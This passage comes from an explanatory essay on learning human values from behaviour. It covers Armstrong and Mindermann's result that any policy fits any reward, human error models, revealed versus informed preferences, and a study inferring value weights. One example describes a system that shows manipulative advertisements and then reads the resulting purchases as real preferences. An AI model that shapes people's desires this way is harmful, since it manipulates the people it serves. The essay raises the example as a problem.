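That confidence may be misplaced, as it was for the observer who misread the walk to the closed shop. Observing more behaviour can make up for a lack of data, but it may not correct a wrong assumption about how people act. The case for learning values from behaviour therefore depends on where the model of how people act comes from.

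### One policy, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could infer without assuming a behavioural model. They use the word *planner* for whatever turns a person's reward into behaviour, including all of the person's biases. In symbols, a planner p takes a reward function R and returns a policy π. A pair (p, R) explains the person's behaviour if

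p(R) = π

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) assumes that the observer already knows the whole policy and how the environment works. It proves that any policy is still compatible with any reward function, because some planner (a rule that turns a reward function into a policy) connects the two. The proof chooses the planner that returns that policy whatever reward it receives.

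For example, all of these pairs explain someone who always fills the kettle:

| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies |
|---|---|---|
| Serves the reward as well as possible | R, which is 1 for a full kettle | The person wants a full kettle |
| Serves the reward as badly as possible | −R, which is −1 for a full kettle | The person hates full kettles and always acts against their own wishes |
| Ignores the reward | 0 everywhere | The person wants nothing |
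| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does in each state | The person wants to make exactly these movements |

The methods in earlier sections avoid this problem by fixing the planner in advance. In the path-level model, a β of 1 with reward R gives every path the same probability as a β of −1 with reward −R. Researchers sensibly assume that β is positive, but they could not have inferred this from any recording.

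Changing the environment, such as by moving a kettle or rehanging a door, doesn't help either. New environments can distinguish two reward functions if the planner stays the same, but a planner that minimises −R acts exactly like one that maximises R in every environment. Whatever policy a robot follows, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half the largest loss that any policy could have under any reward function. The observer can't rule out that reward function, because every reward function is compatible with the person's behaviour.

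### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A pair can't be much simpler than the policy it explains, because applying the planner to the reward produces the policy.

The absurd pairs come very close to this minimum. A program describing someone who wants nothing needs only the policy, an instruction to return it whatever the reward, and a reward of zero. The anti-rational pair in the last row of the table takes only slightly more work, because a programmer can produce it by adding two minus signs to a sensible pair. We therefore can't use a preference for simplicity to tell whether someone wants a full kettle or hates one.

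A sensible pair has to contain extra information about which of the person's actions are mistakes and how bad they are. Suppose this makes it 20 bits longer than the absurd pair in which the person wants nothing. If each extra bit halves a pair's prior probability, the observer will favour the absurd pair by about a million to one. Both pairs predict the behaviour perfectly, so no observation can change those odds.

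Armstrong and Mindermann argue that sensible pairs are longer, but they don't prove it. One of their examples is *anchoring*, in which an irrelevant number affects a decision. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full description of this bias would have to include how strong it is for each person and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes contradict their own earlier judgements.

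The comparison also depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is a single character. But the result about minus signs holds in any language where reversing a sign is easy. Armstrong and Mindermann also considered other measures of simplicity, including ones that count running time, and found that at least some of the absurd pairs still scored well.

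### What can extra assumptions supply?

People often agree when they judge each other's wants and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions not learned from observation. They call these *normative assumptions* because the assumptions concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. One example would be that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, which rules out the explanation that a person filling a kettle hates full kettles.

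Another natural assumption is that people usually mean what they say. Without this assumption, the theorem applies to speech too, because a complete policy includes everything the person would say, and an anti-rational speaker would ask for the opposite of what they wanted. But few people would object to assuming that someone who says "I'd like some tea" wants tea.

Evidence from inside the person's head might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Alice has a full house, and only one of the 990 pairs of cards that Bob could hold would beat it, but Bob is playing very confidently. Alice calls, which is consistent with two opposite goals. She may want the money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and expect to lose because of his confidence.

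If Alice were a computer program, an observer could check whether the program estimated its chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it called when those chances were high or low. The observer would have to know what each part of the program represents, and this is much harder to work out for the parts of a human brain. Watching Alice play other games would help in practice, but the observer would still be relying on normative assumptions.

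*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests a more systematic assumption called *resource rationality*, which is that people make sensible use of limited time, memory and attention. Habits then make sense because they save the effort of planning. This assumption favours planners that save effort and gives no reason to expect someone to work hard against their own wishes. The paper says it may avoid the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified. They had considered a related idea, that biases are efficient in the environments where humans evolved. They thought it would be extremely difficult to apply, and objected that it equates human goals with evolution's.

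The theorem rules out inferring rewards with no assumptions, which hardly anyone tries to do, but it leaves open whether a modest set of assumptions is enough. Excluding absurd explanations of behavior seems easy, but choosing among plausible ones is harder. For example, someone who gambles away their rent every month may love the excitement, misjudge the odds or be unable to stop, and a helpful machine would respond differently in each case. Assuming that people are resource-rational doesn't obviously settle which explanation is right.

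### Would unlimited data be enough?

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers how an observer with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations could find a reasonable approximation of what that person wants. He calls this the "easy goal inference problem" because real observers have far less data and computing power. Even with these advantages, he considers the problem wide open.

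Suppose a cook burns the toast one morning in ten and cuts off the crusts one morning in ten. A robot that is supposed to cook better than this person has to treat burning the toast, but not cutting off the crusts, as a mistake. Predictive accuracy can't provide this distinction, because a perfect model of the cook will do both equally often.

In IRL, the distinction comes from the model of human error, so Christiano calls that model "the main affair". He doubts that describing human imperfections will be any easier than describing human behaviour completely. He also warns that the most likely principled answer to what the brain is optimising is something like reproductive success, which is not what people trying to learn human values want to find.

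This difficulty matters most when a machine has to make better decisions than the people it learns from. A machine that only needs to match an expert can copy the expert's mistakes too. Christiano also accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but he thinks they probably can't work for designing a city or running a company. The toast is an easy case because people agree on what toast is for much more than they agree on what a city is for.

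### What recordings of people leave out

Real observers have recordings instead of complete policies, which adds further problems. Steinhardt and Evans group these under actions, information and plans.

An observer can be wrong about what a person was able to do. Someone who never takes jars from the top shelf may dislike what is in them, or may be unable to reach them. Learning from video also requires deciding what counts as an action. If someone attacks a pilot and the pilot hits back by reflex, the punch may tell us little about the pilot's values. If software labels the punch as an ordinary action, the IRL program will treat it as evidence of those values, and the program has no data on the mental processes that could show whether the label is right.

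The observer can also misjudge what the person knew. Steinhardt and Evans mention forgetting as well as false beliefs like the one about the closed shop. Someone who keeps forgetting a password and resetting it could seem to enjoy resetting passwords.

Delay can mislead an observer as well. In one of their simulations, Alice has nine days to write a paper, and an observer tries to infer how much she values finishing it. Writing the paper lowers her utility by 1. A rational planner would write it on the first day or not at all, so after six days of waiting, an observer using the standard noisy model is very confident that Alice doesn't care about it. When she finishes on the last day, the observer's estimate returns to roughly where it started, because the model treats all her choices as noise. An observer who allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

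Long-term plans are the hardest to infer. Suppose someone does dull exercises for 99 days and takes an important exam on the hundredth. A model that assumes the person enjoys dull exercises predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that correctly assumes the person is studying for the exam, but wrongly predicts two rest days, gets only 98 right. A program that selects models by accuracy will choose the first, which is wrong about what the person wants.

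Steinhardt and Evans think it is reasonable to expect the details of how the person studies to favour the correct account, but they point out that similar expectations have failed before. Linguists believed that sentences have a tree structure, yet models that treated language as a simple sequence predicted the next word better than models built on trees.

The abundant data are also poorly suited to inferring long-term plans. Many companies have brief records of a great many people. A few have years of data about each user, but mainly about what the user does online. Their records might include every evening a student spent reading course notes, but not the exam or job that followed.

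### Acting without endorsing

Correctly inferring what someone is aiming for does not show whether they think it is worth aiming for. Much of economics avoids this question by working with *revealed preferences*. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that this approach starts from choices and treats a preference ordering as a formal way of representing them, without referring to any underlying motive. But if preferences are just patterns of choice, it makes no sense to ask whether someone chose what they preferred. The economist Amartya Sen took up this problem in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973).

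Suppose someone makes coffee at six every morning. An observer who fits a reward to the recordings will conclude that they want coffee at six, whichever of these explanations is true:

| Why they make it | What the person might say | What else the observer could watch |
|---|---|---|
| Job | "I do it for the wages" | What they do on a day off |
| Habit | "I've never thought about it" | What they do after a month away |
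| Compulsion | "I'm trying to give it up" | Whether they ask someone to hide the coffee |
| Pressure | "My father insists on it" | What they do when he is away |

The last column suggests that what people endorse often shows in what they do, which supports learning from behaviour. But the observer still has to decide which actions to trust. Someone might make coffee on 30 mornings and, on one evening, ask a friend to hide the coffee. A method that fits the most common behaviour will give the mornings much more weight. Treating the evening as a better guide to what the person values is another normative assumption.

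In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes several things a machine could align with. Suppose someone who sleeps badly drinks coffee every night at ten, wrongly believing it is decaffeinated. One evening they tell a robot to "put the coffee in the pot".

| The robot follows | What it does |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Tips the whole tin into the pot |
| Expressed intentions | Makes a normal pot of coffee |
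| Revealed preferences | Makes the same coffee every night at ten |
| Informed preferences | Tells the person about the caffeine or switches to decaf |

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) classifies IRL under revealed preferences and says methods that correct for biases can be seen as attempts to recover informed preferences. Gabriel's list also includes a person's interests and values. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) defines values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely a means to something else. On that definition, wanting a full kettle is rarely a value, but being a good host might be.

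*Position* (2024), which compares possible goals for alignment, lists three objections to relying on revealed preferences. People have preferences for things that harm them, they have preferences about how others should behave, and their preferences adapt to their circumstances. For example, someone who has never been able to afford fresh food may stop wanting it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough for robust alignment with values.

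Gabriel's deeper objection is that what people do, or even what they believe, can't settle what anyone ought to do, because people can be mistaken. Someone also has to decide whose behaviour the machine should learn from, and whether to leave out people who behave very badly. Designers can't avoid these moral decisions by having the machine learn from data, because they have to make them when they choose the data.

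### Are preferences the right thing to infer?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that people construct their preferences from more basic reasons and values. Suppose two people buy coffee from the same café every day, one because it is cheap and the other because it pays its staff well. Their choices are identical until a cheaper café opens that pays its staff badly. An observer needs to know their reasons as well as their ranking of cafés to predict what each will do then and to know what each would endorse.

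Some choices may also have no ranking to infer. The paper's example is someone deciding whether to stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty or move to one with material security but no political freedom. They may prefer neither option without regarding the two as equally good. If the options were exactly equal, adding £10 to one would make the person prefer it, and it clearly wouldn't. A reward function gives each option a number, so it can only rank one above the other or treat them as equal.

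Defenders of reward learning have several answers. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* points out that reward functions can encode any desired behaviour, although they may have to depend on the whole history instead of the current state. This extra flexibility makes the reward even harder to infer. A more promising answer is to estimate what people would want if they were better informed. Russell also notes that researchers have extended *assistance games*, the newer name for cooperative IRL, to people who don't know their own preferences.

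Russell lists changes in people's preferences and conflicts between people as open problems. Changing preferences are especially difficult for a machine that learns from behaviour, because the machine may be causing the changes. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then infers from their purchases that they really like the products. The advertisements may have given people a new desire or overridden the desires they already had, and the sales figures fit both explanations.

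### One task or a whole life?

These objections apply much more strongly to some uses than to others. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* credits Christiano with distinguishing *narrow* value learning, which aims to learn enough about a person's goals to help them with particular tasks, from *ambitious* value learning, which aims to learn their values as a whole. Gabriel similarly distinguishes minimalist alignment, which ties a machine to some plausible scheme of human values and avoids unsafe outcomes, from maximalist alignment, which seeks the best scheme for a whole society.

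An inferred reward can work well for narrow purposes without capturing anyone's deeper values. When people buy groceries or plan a journey, they are usually willing to trade quality against cost or time against comfort, so it is reasonable to represent their preferences with a single score. Google Maps can recommend better routes without information about whether its users wish they drove less. People can also check the result soon afterwards, and a mistake usually does little harm.

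Rewards learned from separate tasks are hard to combine into an account of a person's values, partly because each reward has its own scale. A full kettle might be worth 1 in a model of someone making tea, and arriving on time might be worth 1 in a model of the same person's commute. Neither set of recordings shows how many full kettles a punctual arrival is worth. To find out, the observer needs to see the person choose between them, perhaps on a morning when making tea would make them late. Putting ten tasks on one scale takes at least nine such comparisons, and the results may change with the person's circumstances. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes combining context-specific rewards as solving several narrow problems and "stitching together the answers", and argues that a general assistant would need more than this.

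Learning a person's goals in a narrow task may still be useful preparation for aligning AI with human values. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) suggests that the ability to understand human preferences could be a step towards that alignment, even though preferences can be misinformed, irrational or unethical.

### An attempt to learn value systems

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to infer values explicitly. They define a person's *value system* as the weight they give each value. Their method first learns what each value means in a given setting from comparisons between pairs of paths. It then uses maximum entropy IRL to infer the weights from behaviour.

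They had to supply or assume a good deal in advance:

- the names of all the values that matter in the setting
- a meaning for each value that everyone shares
- experts' ratings of how much better one path serves a value than another
- people who choose rationally according to their values, and consider other goals only to break ties
- an overall score that is a weighted sum of the values, with no negative weights

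The method was tested on simulated agents in two settings. In the first, a firefighter in a burning building had to balance professionalism (following good practice) against proximity (saving people even at great risk). After 10,000 comparisons for each value, the method recovered almost exactly the weights that agents gave the two values. For an agent with true weights of 0.4 and 0.6, for example, it learned 0.401 and 0.601.

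The second setting was a map of 714 road segments based on part of Shanghai. The simulated drivers weighed sustainability (low fuel use), comfort and efficiency (short travel times). The inferred weights reproduced every driver's routes, apart from ties, but some of the weights were wrong:

| True weights for sustainability, comfort and efficiency | Learned weights |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.009, 0.982, 0.009 |
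| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.335, 0.351, 0.314 |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 |

The simulated driver in the last row gives no weight to sustainability, but the method estimates that weight at about 15 per cent. Fast roads on this map also tend to save fuel, so different weights can lead to the same routes. More recordings wouldn't have helped, because the researchers had already given the program each driver's complete policy.

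The error would matter if the city opened a faster road that took more fuel to drive. Suppose driving on it saves one unit of time, uses four extra units of fuel and is equally comfortable. The new road raises the driver's score by 0.67 under the true weights but lowers it by about 0.15 under the learned weights, so a car using the learned weights would avoid a road that the driver would have taken.

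Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that a multicultural society may not share one meaning for each value, and that they haven't yet tested the method on real data about sequences of decisions. The assumption that people act mainly on their values is just as restrictive. If a delivery driver takes the fastest road because an employer tracks the van, the method will infer that the driver values efficiency.
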